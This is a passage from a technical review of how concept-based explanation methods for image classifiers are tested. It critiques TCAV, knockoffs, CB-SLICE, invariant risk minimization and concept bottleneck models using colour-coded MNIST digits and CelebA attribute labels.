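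The proof covers colours as they enter the network, but later layers can rearrange them. A network that relies on colour must eventually assign red and cyan digits to the same class, so a single direction may be enough in the last layer. An analyst who knows about both colours could also fit a separate vector to each, because a flat boundary can always cut one corner off the colour cube. Using a single vector is therefore mainly a problem in early layers and for concepts that nobody knew to be mixed. *FastCAV* (2025), a faster way of computing the vectors of Kim and colleagues, still takes poor linear separation to mean that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept. For a colour pair, poor separation may only mean that the concept has two parts.

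Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili avoid the linear boundary by copying the network's later layers, weights included, and retraining the copy to detect the concept. They then run the original and the copy on a sample of unlabelled images and check four relations between the predicted class and the detected concept:

- Necessary: every image in the class has the concept.
- Sufficient: every image with the concept is in the class.
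- Negative necessary: no image in the class has the concept.
- Negative sufficient: every image outside the class has the concept.

The score for "necessary" depends on the number of counterexamples $F$, which are images in the class but without the concept. If $TP$ images have both and $TN$ have neither, then

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + F}, \qquad R = \frac{TN}{TN + F}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

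The final score averages $F_1$ over all thresholds for turning the two networks' outputs into yes or no. The other relations use the same formula with the class and concept swapped or negated.

On the colour-coded digits, the colour pair of 1 scored 0.86 as necessary for class 1 and 0.93 as negative necessary for class 0. The 0.93 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because a colour pair unrelated to the digits would score 0.90 as negative necessary, but only 0.18 as necessary. These baselines assume ten equally common digits, ten equally common colour pairs and clear yes-or-no outputs. $P$ is then 0.01/0.10 and $R$ is 0.81/0.90 for "necessary", and both are 0.09/0.10 for "negative necessary".

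For the version with random colours, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili report only that the results were similar to those for random captions on photographs, where all four scores were small. The calculation suggests that at least one of the four scores should be large with ten digits, so the figures would have been useful.

They call the relations causal, but the scores have the same weakness as ConExp. If the sample follows the training rule, colour will get a perfect score for "necessary" even when the network ignores it. To avoid this, the sample has to include digits in the wrong colours, as a test set with reversed colours would.

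The colour code also cannot distinguish necessity from sufficiency, since each pair belongs to exactly one digit and is both necessary and sufficient for it. Colouring every 3 and half of the 8s red would separate the two, because red would then be necessary for a 3 but not sufficient. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a version of TCAV that averages the sensitivities instead of counting their signs measures how necessary a concept is, not how sufficient.

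### How the linear methods did

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili did not report TCAV or IBD scores for the coloured digits. They compared TCAV's directional sensitivities with their own method on photographs of cats and dogs, each with the correct animal's name written on it. The caption "cat" never appeared on a dog in training, yet moving the activations towards "cat" raised the score for "dog" on every image in the sample, which gives a TCAV score of 1.0. Their method scored the caption close to 1 as negative necessary. The sample contained both captions on both animals, so a network that ignored the captions could not have produced the same result.

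The linear boundary was not the only cause of the failure, because the sensitivities were just as misleading when the retrained copy served as the concept classifier. A gradient describes a tiny step from the current activations, while replacing a caption is a large change. A separate test in an early layer isolated the effect of the boundary. The two negative relations scored 0.78 and 0.89 with the retrained copy, but all four relations scored about the same with a linear classifier, which hid the planted relation.

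Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) splits a class's decision into a sum of concept directions. It works only on convolutional layers, so Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili tested it on a network for recognising places. They took the top seven concepts for each class from IBD and their own method, and asked three people which were irrelevant. For "soccer field", IBD's list included "ice rink" and "telephone booth", while their own list had no irrelevant concepts. This shows which explanation people find plausible, but a network could use the wire mesh of a cage to recognise a soccer field, and nobody measured whether this one did.

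Crabbé and van der Schaar's regions suit the colour pairs better than a vector, because a region can consist of two separate clusters. They tested regions on a network for ordinary grey MNIST with four concepts: loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature. For each concept, they used 200 images that contained it and 200 that didn't. Across classes and concepts, the region score correlated at 1.00 with the true share of a class's images that contain the concept. TCAV's score correlated at only 0.60, and TCAV missed, for instance, the curvature of a 2.

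However, the true share is a strange target for TCAV, which is supposed to measure a concept's influence. If 90% of the threes are red and the layer still encodes colour, the region score for red is about 0.9 whether or not the network uses colour. Regions solve the problem of finding a mixed concept, but their score reflects how common the concept is in the images more than how much it affects the decision.

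### Knockoff copies of a concept

The six-colour experiment concerns the opposite error, listing colour as important when it does not matter. In *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023) used six colours for MNIST digits and asked which concepts matter for predicting the digit. The main text treats colour as unimportant but does not say how colours were assigned. If they were independent of the digits, each colour would appear in about a sixth of the images of every digit.

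They try to limit the false discovery rate, the share of selected concepts that are in fact unimportant, averaged over repeated experiments. Their tool is the knockoff, an artificial copy of a concept that behaves like the original but contains no extra information about the class. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the images in two and train a VAE on the first part.
2. Use its encoder to turn each image in the second part into $p$ numbers, $z_1, \dots, z_p$. These are the candidate concepts, and people can name them later by watching what changes in the redrawn digit.
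3. Generate a knockoff $\tilde{z}_j$ of each number without looking at the digit labels. Swapping any of the numbers with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all $2p$ numbers unchanged.
4. Fit one linear model that predicts the digit from all $2p$ numbers, with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero.
5. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight from that of the original: $W_j = |b_j| - |\tilde{b}_j|$.
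6. Choose a target rate $q$, such as 0.1, and find the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Then select every concept with $W_j \ge t$.

An unimportant concept is no more useful to the linear model than its knockoff, so its $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of concepts with $W_j$ at or below $-t$ therefore roughly estimates the number of unimportant concepts at or above $t$. If 20 concepts are at or above $t$ and one is at or below $-t$, the ratio is (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1, and all 20 pass at $q = 0.1$.

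Because of the added 1, the ratio can fall to 0.1 only if at least ten concepts are above the threshold, even with none on the negative side. In a model with colour, rotation and five shape concepts, no concept could therefore be selected at this level, however strongly colour predicts the digit.

"Unimportant" also has a technical meaning. *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (2025) uses the standard definition, in which a variable is unimportant if it is independent of the outcome once all the other variables are known. Even a colour that matches the digit 90% of the time is therefore unimportant if the shape concepts already determine the digit. Xu and colleagues' guarantee instead treats a variable as unimportant if its weight in the best linear model is zero. The outcome in both cases is the true digit, so explaining an existing classifier would require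 replacing the true digits with the classifier's predictions.

Xu and colleagues tested the guarantee on artificial class labels so that they would know which concepts mattered. They computed the labels from concepts learned from CelebA faces, giving a few of them random non-zero weights. Knockoffs kept the false discovery rate below 0.1, while selecting every concept with a non-zero weight in an ordinary penalised model mostly failed to do so.

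On the coloured digits, knockoffs with an ordinary VAE selected over 80% of the encoded numbers, including those that seemed to represent colour and brightness. The knockoff guarantee may still have held despite these apparent errors, because it applies to the encoded numbers, whatever people call them. If the number called "colour" also changes the shape of a stroke slightly, it does help to predict the digit, so selecting it is correct even though its name is misleading.

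Xu and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the weights of the digit-predicting model while the VAE is still learning. Knockoffs then kept shape and width but left out colour and brightness. The selected numbers predicted the digit as accurately as the full set did, and more accurately than the ordinary VAE's numbers. (The paper plots these accuracies without giving values.)

The comparison changes both the penalty and the weight on prediction errors, which Xu and colleagues kept at 100 times the penalty. Their VAE therefore learned from the digit labels, unlike the ordinary one. This could account for the higher accuracy and perhaps for the missing colour. They also chose the four numbers they discuss by looking at redrawn digits, so colour was one example picked by eye, not a systematic test.

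A more direct check supports the selections. When each number was moved from −3 to 3 and the digit was redrawn, a separate classifier's answer tended to change more often for the numbers that knockoffs had selected.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) later applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small language model. From the 512 most active features of a sparse autoencoder for the model, it selected 129 as related to the sentiment of film reviews, at $q = 0.1$. Enkhbayar concludes that at most 10% of these are false, but the 10% limit applies to the average over repeated experiments, so the share in a single experiment can be higher. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no relevant signal, but knockoffs don't limit how many relevant features are missed.

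Enkhbayar also drew the copies from a normal distribution, although one of the top features is active on only 5% of the sentences and zero on the rest. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, lists how such a mismatch affects the guarantee as a current research question.

### Red ink on a single pair

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) made colour a rare cue. Each image in their MNIST-Sum dataset shows two digits from 0 to 3 side by side, and the class is their sum. The classifier is a concept bottleneck model with eight digit concepts, such as "1 on the left", and a ninth concept, "red".

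Only the pair (1,1) is ever red. Of its 250 training images, 225 are red and 25 are plain. The pair (2,2) has 25 images, all plain, and each of the other 14 pairs has 250. This makes 3,775 training images in total, and the validation set has the same counts. Red therefore guarantees a sum of 2, but it appears in only 30% of the images with that sum and 6% of all images.

The paper leaves the rendering unclear. It describes colouring the digits red, but also gives the images a single greyscale channel, which cannot hold red. After an ordinary greyscale conversion, a red stroke would be about 30% as bright as a white one, and "red" would really mean "dim". The models could evidently see some difference:

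| Model | Red (1,1) | Plain (1,1) | (2,2) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 35.7% | 0% |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The second part of the bottleneck is a single linear layer that receives each concept as a yes or no. If the model identifies both digits correctly in red and plain images, only the "red" input to this layer differs, so any difference in the answer must come from that value, and no paired renderings are needed to show it.

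The layer could identify the correct sum without using red. For digits $l$ and $r$, it could give each possible sum $s$ the score $2s(l + r) - s^2$, which is linear in the digits and highest at $s = l + r$. For (1,1), the sums 1, 2 and 3 would score 3, 4 and 3. The models must have learned something other than this rule from these particular images.

CB-SLICE looks for groups of images that a model gets wrong for the same reason. It collects the validation errors and picks out the concepts that most affect the predicted sum when set to 0 or 1. It keeps up to ten concepts per class, so it keeps all nine in this dataset. It then clusters the errors by the model's confidence in each concept, favouring clusters whose images share the same true and predicted concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to it.

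The method had to find the plain (1,1) images, because the models made no errors on the red ones, and it did. For each of the two planted groups, plain (1,1) and (2,2), Konforti and colleagues took the best-matching cluster and measured what share of its ten most typical images belonged to the group. The average was 100% for the joint model and 95% for the sequential one. HiBug2, the best of the competing methods on these models, reached 50% on both.

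Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that part of this lead comes from looking only at errors. Based on the reported accuracies, the joint model makes 123 validation errors, 25 of them on plain (1,1) images. That group therefore accounts for 20% of the errors, compared with 0.7% of all validation images.

CB-SLICE also found an error that nobody had planted. In some images of (0,2), the model misread the 2 on the right as a 0 and gave the sum as 0. The description of the cluster included both "no 2 on the right" and "0 on the right". In the plain (1,1) images, by contrast, the model recognised the digits but added them wrongly. Correcting the (0,2) error therefore calls for more varied handwritten 2s rather than the extra plain (1,1) pairs needed for the other error.

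Konforti and colleagues call the misreading systematic, but both bottleneck models classified 97.2% of the (0,2) images correctly, which leaves at most seven errors. Testing the models on new images with similar 2s would show whether the pattern is real. The evidence is slightly better for a second unplanned error, where the model read the right-hand 3 in (3,3) as a 2 and answered 5. The joint model made 12 errors on that pair, and the sequential model made 17.

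### Why a useless colour is needed

Digits whose colour is decisive can show that a method misses an important concept, but not that it lists concepts regardless of their importance. Almost any layer separates the colours, so a method that ranks concepts by how well a layer encodes them passes on the colour-coded digits without measuring whether the model uses colour. Only the randomly coloured digits, where colour is useless, reveal this flaw.

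One useless colour is not enough to estimate a method's false-alarm rate. A method with a 10% rate would pass a single test nine times out of ten. Ruling out that rate at the 5% level would take 29 independent useless concepts with no false alarms, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. To get that many, a researcher could plant small marks, borders and background shades at random, then use paired renderings to confirm that the network ignores them.

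The false-alarm rate differs from the false discovery rate, which knockoffs control. If a method selects 5 of 50 useless concepts along with 5 useful ones, its false-alarm rate is 10%, but half of the concepts it selects are useless. Measuring the false discovery rate requires decisive and useless concepts in the same images. Including both also catches a method that never reports any concept as important, which would get a perfect score if tested only on useless concepts.

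## Digit colour rules that change between training and test

If the test set reverses the colour rule used in training, a network that relies on colour gets most test images wrong. Researchers mostly use this design to develop networks that ignore misleading cues. It can also help test explanations, because the fall in accuracy is evidence, independent of any explanation method, that the network relies on colour.

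### A recipe with noisy labels

The most widely copied version comes from Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. It has two training sets and a test set, which differ only in how often colour disagrees with the label:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 0.25.
3. Copy the resulting label into a colour code, and flip the code with probability $p$. This probability is 0.2 in one training set, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test set.
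4. Colour the digit red if its code is 1 and green if it is 0.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the data, lists 30,000 images in each training set and 10,000 in the test set.

A classifier that looks only at colour is right whenever step 3 left the code alone, so its accuracy is $1 - p$. One that looks only at shape, and reads every digit correctly, is right whenever step 2 left the label alone:

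| | Training set, $p = 0.2$ | Training set, $p = 0.1$ | Test set, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The label noise makes shape less reliable than colour during training, and combining the two cues is no better than using colour alone. Across both training sets, colour is right and shape wrong on 21% of images, and shape is right and colour wrong on 11%, so following colour whenever they conflict gives higher accuracy. The best possible accuracy on new images coloured as in training is therefore 85%.

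Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on these images and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network's 87.4% is above the 85% limit, so it must have memorised some of the flipped labels. Its 17.1% on the test set is above the 10% of a pure colour classifier, so it made some use of shape. To estimate how much, let $q$ be the share of conflicts in which the network sides with shape. In the test set, shape is right and colour wrong on 67.5% of images, and the reverse holds on 2.5%. Both are right on 7.5%. The accuracy is then

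$$0.075 + 0.675\,q + 0.025\,(1 - q) = 0.10 + 0.65\,q$$

An accuracy of 17.1% gives $q \approx 0.11$ if the network identifies shapes correctly and classifies by shape equally often in both kinds of conflict. Repainting a digit should then change the network's answer about 89% of the time. Comparing renderings of the same digit in different colours could confirm this.

Invariant risk minimization exploits the difference between the two training sets. A prediction based on colour deserves 80% confidence in one set and 90% in the other, so no single rule fits both, whereas a prediction based on shape deserves 75% in each. The method penalises a network for each training set $e$ by

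$$\left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\; R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's output, $R^e$ is its average loss on that set, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The penalty is zero only if making all predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss. The network still lost 3.9 points between training and test, against 0.5 for the network that saw grey images, so it probably kept some reliance on colour.

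These three networks would make a good test for an explanation method. The grey network receives the same input for the red and green versions of a digit, so any explanation that says colour affects its predictions is wrong. Colour should matter a great deal to the ordinary network and only a little to the invariant one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also trains on a version where the label's relation to colour is stable and its relation to the digit changes. That version would help to catch a method that always ranks colour first.

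The recipe is still in use. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) keeps the label noise and flips the colour code with probability 0.1 in training and 0.9 at test. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) drops the noise. In training, 95% of the digits 0 to 4 and 5% of the digits 5 to 9 are red, and at test half of each group is red.

A balanced test set like this one produces a smaller drop than a reversed one. If a network reads every shape correctly but follows colour in a share $s$ of conflicts, its accuracy falls by $0.45s$ when conflicts rise from 5% to 50%, and by $0.90s$ when they rise from 5% to 95%. The same network therefore looks twice as dependent on colour in the reversed test, so drops from different papers are comparable only after correcting for the proportion of conflicts.

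### A heat map on the right digit

The experiment mentioned earlier, in which accuracy fell from 100% in training to 23% at test, comes from *Right for the Right Concept*, by Wolfgang Stammer, Patrick Schramowski and Kristian Kersting. The paper also includes a heat map, made with a common method called Grad-CAM, for a zero that the network misclassified as a nine. The zero had the colour of the training nines. The map highlighted its strokes.

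This map rules out some explanations, such as a cue in the background, but it would look the same whether the network misread the digit's shape or followed its colour. Stammer and colleagues could tell that colour was the likely cause only because they knew the colours of the training digits. Someone who had just the network and the map might assume the network had misread the shape and try to fix the mistake by collecting more handwritten zeros.

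*TextCAM* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a classifier for cubes, balls and cylinders that had learned to use colour as a shortcut. Suppressing the internal channels most associated with colour raised the classifier's accuracy on 300 colour-balanced images from 75.7% to 84.3%, or 26 more images classified correctly. The Grad-CAM maps still highlighted the same regions, even though the network now depended less on colour.

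The limitation also affects attempts to correct a network through its heat maps. One method, Right for the Right Reasons, penalises the network for using pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. *Learning to Look* (2025) lists the method's results on two versions of MNIST. In one, a grey patch near the edge of the image indicates the digit, and the method raised accuracy from 52.8% to 99.0%. In the other, the ink colour indicates the digit, and accuracy stayed at 0.1%. A person can mark the patch as irrelevant, but not the coloured pixels, because they also form the digit.

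### A biased network's own vector for "red"

An accurate concept vector can identify colour as a feature a network uses, which a heat map cannot do. *Concept Distillation*, by Avani Gupta, Saurabh Saini and P. J. Narayanan, suggests that a network trained on a colour rule may be a poor source of such a vector. Each digit in their training set had its own colour, and every zero was red. The test set inverted the colours, so that red became cyan, and the network's accuracy fell to about 0%.

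They fitted a CAV for "red" by separating red patches from patches of other colours. They then measured its cosine similarity with the activations for different kinds of image. They repeated this with DINO, a large network trained on many images without labels, which served as a "teacher". A small additional network translated the teacher's activations into the biased network's activation space, which gave a third vector:

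| Source of the "red" vector | Red patches | Red zeros | Red non-zeros | Non-red zeros |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Teacher | 0.084 | −0.013 | −0.009 | 0.005 |
| Translated teacher | 0.287 | −0.044 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Biased network | −0.023 | −0.019 | −0.013 | 0.000 |

A vector for "red" should match red patches best. Both teacher vectors do, but the biased network's vector matches red patches least. Gupta and colleagues conclude that this network confuses "red" with "red zero".

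If the biased network's own CAV represented "red zero", red zeros should score higher than red non-zeros and non-red zeros, but they score lower than both. All four values are also within 0.023 of zero, so the CAV hardly matches anything. It is safer to say that the CAV failed to capture red, even though the network depended almost entirely on colour. A poor CAV is therefore not evidence that a network ignores the concept.

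The teacher vectors are not clearly better at recognising red digits. In both rows, non-red zeros score higher than red zeros and red non-zeros. The vectors seem to have learned something about red patches that does not carry over to thin red strokes on black.

Better evidence for the teacher comes from what happened when they used the vectors to correct the network. They continued its training with an added penalty:

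$$L_C = \left| \cos\!\left(\nabla L,\; v_C\right) \right|$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of a loss with respect to the activations and $v_C$ is the vector for colour. The penalty is zero when the two are perpendicular, which means a small step along $v_C$ does not change the loss. Accuracy on the inverted colours reached 27.0% with vectors from the biased network and 41.8% with translated teacher vectors. Adding another penalty from earlier work raised the accuracy with teacher vectors to 50.9%. *Learning to Look* later reported 64.9% with a different method.

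Even the corrected network still used colour. It scored 50.9% on inverted colours and 46.6% on random ones, while a network that ignored colour would get the same accuracy on both.

The TCAV scores are harder to interpret. The score for the concept "colour" fell from 0.52 before the correction to 0.21 after it, which Gupta and colleagues present as a reduction in bias. But the uncorrected network depended completely on colour, and 0.52 is about what a meaningless direction would give. The choice of concept may explain this. They fitted the vector to coloured patches against random shapes, so it represents "coloured" in general. Every digit in the dataset is coloured, so moving towards "coloured" should not favour one digit over another. A score of 0.21 also means that the sensitivity has the same sign on 79% of images, which we would not expect from a network indifferent to colour.

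### A sound concept graph with colour-dependent inputs

Concept bottleneck models let people inspect which concepts feed into a prediction, so they might seem safer here. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a task where the model classifies digits as odd or even, using the digit and its colour as concepts. In the training set, all odd digits were green, and even digits were red or blue with equal probability. In the test set, even digits were green and odd digits were red or blue.

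The validation set is 10% of the training images, held out and coloured by the training rule. A classifier that labels green digits "odd" and all others "even" therefore scores 100% in training and validation but 0% at test.

They compared six types of model. As a control, they also trained and tested each on digits with random colours:

| Model | How it predicts odd or even | Accuracy with random colours |
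|---|---|---:|
| Ordinary network | Directly from image features | 91.2% |
| Bottleneck, linear | Weighted sum of the concepts | 93.9% |
| Bottleneck, nonlinear | Small network on the concepts | 93.6% |
| Concept embedding model | From a vector for each concept | 93.7% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | From concepts with modelled correlations | 94.0% |
| Causally reliable bottleneck | From concepts linked in a causal graph | 94.2% |

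The six models' accuracies are within three points of each other with random colours, but all six models fail with the reversed rule. The paper plots these accuracies without giving values, except for one result described below.

The causally reliable model builds its graph in two stages. A standard algorithm first looks for statistical links in the training data, and here it found one between colour and oddness. A language model then checks whether changing one concept would change the other, and here it removed that link. In the finished graph, only the digit leads to the answer.

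The graph has no arrow from colour to the answer. That is correct for numbers but misleading about the model, which has to read the digit from the image and learned to do so on images where green digits were always odd. It might mistake a green 4 for a 9 and answer "odd". The explanation would then be "odd, because it is a 9", with no mention of colour, even though repainting the 4 red might correct the answer. The missing arrow shows only that colour has no direct route to the answer through the concepts.

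When De Felice and colleagues replaced the predicted digit with the true one, the causally reliable model reached about 90% accuracy, the largest improvement of any model. This supports their view that the graph helps, because the model's last step had learned to use the digit. But the true digit completely determines the answer, so we would expect 100%. Another network computes the weights of that last step from the image, so colour may still influence them.

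They also replaced the predicted colour with the true colour. This had no effect in any model, which they take to confirm the learned bias. I expect an unbiased model would give the same result, because the predicted colour is nearly always right already. Setting the colour of a green 4 to "red" would be more informative.

### Finding the misleading colour without colour labels

The methods so far need somebody to suspect colour. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, try to find the misleading cue from a network's mistakes. They need an audit set, meaning held-out images with the correct digit labels, but no colour labels. For the digit 2, for example, the method works as follows:

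1. Cut patches from the images that the network classifies as 2 and record their activations in the last layer before the output.
2. Split these activations into a few recurring patterns with non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes each activation vector as a sum of patterns with weights of zero or more. Each pattern is a candidate concept.
3. Collect the 2s that the network missed and the other digits that it mistook for a 2.
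4. Move the activations $a$ of each mistake in the direction that corrects it, $a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$, where $L$ is the loss for the true label and $d$ is the step size. The network itself does not change.
5. Check which concepts this step switches on (from zero to a positive weight) or off.

The reasoning is that a missed 2 already has the shape of a 2. If the network expects 2s to be blue, what a red 2 lacks is blue, so the correction should switch "blue" on. A blue 7 mistaken for a 2 has the colour without the shape, so the correction should switch "blue" off. The bias score of concept $k$ for class $y$ is

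$$S_{y,k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{\text{FN}}^{y,k} + E_{\text{FP}}^{y,k}\right)$$

where $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the share of missed images on which the concept switches on, minus the share on which it switches off. $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the reverse for images wrongly assigned to the class. If "blue" switches on in 70 of 100 missed 2s, switches off in 30 of 50 false 2s, and never does the opposite, its score is (0.70 + 0.60)/2 = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts above 0.55.

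In the coloured MNIST, each digit had its own colour 95% of the time. The researchers trained ten small networks and audited them on images with the training colours, with colours unrelated to the digit, and with a different colour for each digit. To name a flagged concept, they gave its 100 strongest patches to a separate image classifier that can produce almost any word. For the digit 2, whose training colour was blue, the five most frequent labels were "blue point", "blue", "bleu", "wavelet" and "bluepoint".

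They report that whenever a class had a flagged concept, the right colour appeared systematically among the top five labels. That is a good result for a method without colour labels, but it leaves out the classes with no flagged concept. On average, the method flagged 4.9 concepts per network with the training colours, 5.7 with unrelated colours and 2.7 with different ones. Since there were ten biased classes, several must usually have had no flagged concept.

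The method never flagged a concept for the digit 9, which was coloured grey, in any run or with any audit set. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network treats grey as a default and does not encode it strongly. That is plausible, but nobody repainted the nines to see whether the network relied on grey at all, so the method may have been right to flag nothing.

The digit 3 was yellow in training, and the method never flagged a concept for it when the audit set had red threes. The paper gives no reason. One possible explanation is that a red 3 already activates the "yellow" concept slightly, because yellow consists of red and green light. The score only counts a concept whose weight goes from zero to positive, so it would miss one whose weight was already positive and increased.

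In the control networks, which were trained without a colour rule, no concept scored above 0.7, but the method still flagged 1.4 to 2.1 concepts per network at the chosen threshold of 0.55. These concepts had almost no correlation with colour, so the method did not wrongly report a colour bias. However, an analyst who didn't know the true cue would have had to find out what the flagged concepts were.

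Removing the flagged concepts from the activations lowered the networks' accuracy on their worst combination of digit and colour from 31.2% to 30.4%, 23.0% or 15.0%, depending on the audit set. It should have raised accuracy if the concepts contained only colour. Removing the same number of random concepts lowered accuracy further, to 19.1%, 11.1% and 4.6%. The flagged concepts therefore had some special connection to colour, but their directions probably also carried information about shape, which can happen even when a concept is named correctly. The same procedure did, however, improve worst-group accuracy on faces.

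### From a drop in accuracy to a correct explanation

If a network's accuracy differs sharply between two test sets that contain the same digits in different colours, colour affects its predictions. This difference is not enough to show that an explanation listing colour is correct, because an explanation usually includes claims beyond the fact that colour matters somewhere, and we cannot check those claims using overall accuracy.

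Take two networks trained on the earlier design, with 90% of threes and 10% of eights in red, and suppose that both can read every shape. Network A recognises every 8 by shape but accepts a 3 only if it is red. Network B treats the digits alike and follows colour in half of all conflicts:

| | Training colours | Reversed colours | Answers changed by repainting a 3 | Answers changed by repainting an 8 |
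|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Network A | 95% | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Network B | 95% | 55% | 50% | 50% |

Networks A and B both lose 40 points of accuracy, but the explanation "colour matters for threes but not for eights" is correct only for network A. Reporting accuracy for each digit would distinguish them in this case.

New colours can also lower accuracy simply because they are unfamiliar. Inverting the colours, as *Concept Distillation* does, can produce shades that no training digit had. The wrong answers help distinguish this effect from reliance on a colour rule. A network that relies on the rule should predict the digit that had that colour in training, as with the zero classified as a nine, while unfamiliar colours should produce more scattered mistakes.

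The absence of a drop is weak evidence too, because colour can change a score without changing the answer. Examining the network's internal representations can help. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), an ordinary network's representations of coloured digits formed two clusters by colour, while a network trained to resist the colour rule represented the red and green versions of the same digit almost identically. The second result is more informative, because if two versions have the same representation, everything computed from it must be the same. Separate clusters show only that the first network encodes colour, not that it uses it.

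Accuracy is more useful for comparing an explanation across several networks. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) pasted a microscope-lens artefact into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, trained ten networks, and measured how much of each network's accuracy depended on the artefact. Its method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among the listed concepts and the class. The artefact's share in the output layer rose from about 0% to 43% across the networks as their dependence on it increased.

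They also show how a real shortcut can make the wrong concept look important. One network had learned to use the microscope artefact but had never seen a timestamp. They audited it on images where the two artefacts often appeared together, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.95. The timestamp's score from a linear classifier on the activations rose with the correlation. One type of CAV gave the timestamp between 0.5% and 11% of the total importance, while ICON gave it less than 1%. An analyst who then compared accuracy with and without both artefacts would have seen a drop that seemed to confirm that the timestamp mattered.

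ICON avoids the mistake by assigning variation shared between concepts to the one that contributes most. This works only if the list of concepts includes the real shortcut. Without "microscope" on the list, ICON would probably attribute some of the microscope's effect to the timestamp. Rane and colleagues also assume that a network cannot rely on an artefact absent from its training data, but an unfamiliar timestamp could still change the network's output. Adding only the timestamp to the same images would show whether it does, just as repainting a digit shows whether its colour affects the output.

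## Concepts in CelebA faces

CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, so a researcher can test an explanation method on it without planting a concept. But some labels are wrong, some are matters of opinion, and many attributes tend to occur together. Some attributes are also much more common than others. In one sample of about 10,000 images, 81% were labelled "No Beard" and 3% were labelled "Wearing Hat".

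### How reliable the labels are

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 faces. They agreed on at least 95% of the faces for only 12 of the 40 attributes. For "High Cheekbones", they disagreed on 512 faces, about as many as if they had labelled at random.

They also looked for copies of the same picture within CelebA and found 5,068 pairs. The two copies may differ in brightness or other edits, but the face is the same, so the supplied labels should match. The last column below is calculated from their counts. It takes the pairs in which at least one copy has the attribute, and gives the share in which the other copy does not:

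| Attribute | Disagreements between two people, per 1,000 faces | Share of copies with the attribute | Pairs with conflicting labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 5% | 4% |
| Male | 23 | 44% | 1% |
| Wearing Necktie | 27 | 10% | 24% |
| Blond Hair | 101 | 16% | 13% |
| Pale Skin | 237 | 5% | 45% |
| Brown Hair | 284 | 21% | 30% |
| Pointy Nose | 490 | 28% | 47% |
| High Cheekbones | 512 | 47% | 13% |

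"Pale Skin" does badly on both measures. The two people disagreed on 237 faces, so at least one of them must have called 119 or more faces (12%) pale, while CelebA's labels mark about 5% as pale. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) sorts the attributes into subjective and non-subjective ones. It classes pale skin as non-subjective, but notes that this attribute is the one clear outlier when compared with the agreement figures.

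Outsiders can't agree on which faces have "High Cheekbones", yet the supplied labels are fairly stable across copies. The labelling company may have followed an unpublished rule. A network could learn that rule well, and an explanation that mentions "high cheekbones" would then be accurate about the labels but mean something different to most readers.

For the 12 attributes that people can label consistently, Wu and colleagues also checked the supplied labels against a consensus. Positive labels were wrong much more often than negative ones. For "Goatee", 57% of the positive labels were wrong. Of the images labelled "Wearing Necktie", 30% showed no necktie, while only 1% of the images without the label showed one. Wu and colleagues judged cropped faces, and suspect that the company saw the full photographs, where more of the ties were visible.

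Such errors weaken any comparison between images with and without a concept. Let $\mu_1$ be the average output of a classifier on faces that really have the concept and $\mu_0$ its average on the others. If a share $e_1$ of the positive labels and a share $e_0$ of the negative labels are wrong, and the errors are random, the difference between the two labelled groups is

$$\left[(1-e_1)\mu_1 + e_1\mu_0\right] - \left[e_0\mu_1 + (1-e_0)\mu_0\right] = (1 - e_1 - e_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

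This leaves 69% of the real difference for neckties, 42% for goatees and 97% for eyeglasses. A method could therefore appear to underestimate the effect of goatees when the error is in the labels.

### The official split and the people in it

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists CelebA's official split as 162,770 training images, 19,867 validation images and 19,962 test images. Wu and colleagues describe the split as subject-disjoint, meaning that nobody appears in more than one part. *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018) reports 1,000 people in the test set, or about 20 images each. It also found that the labels for one person can conflict between photographs.

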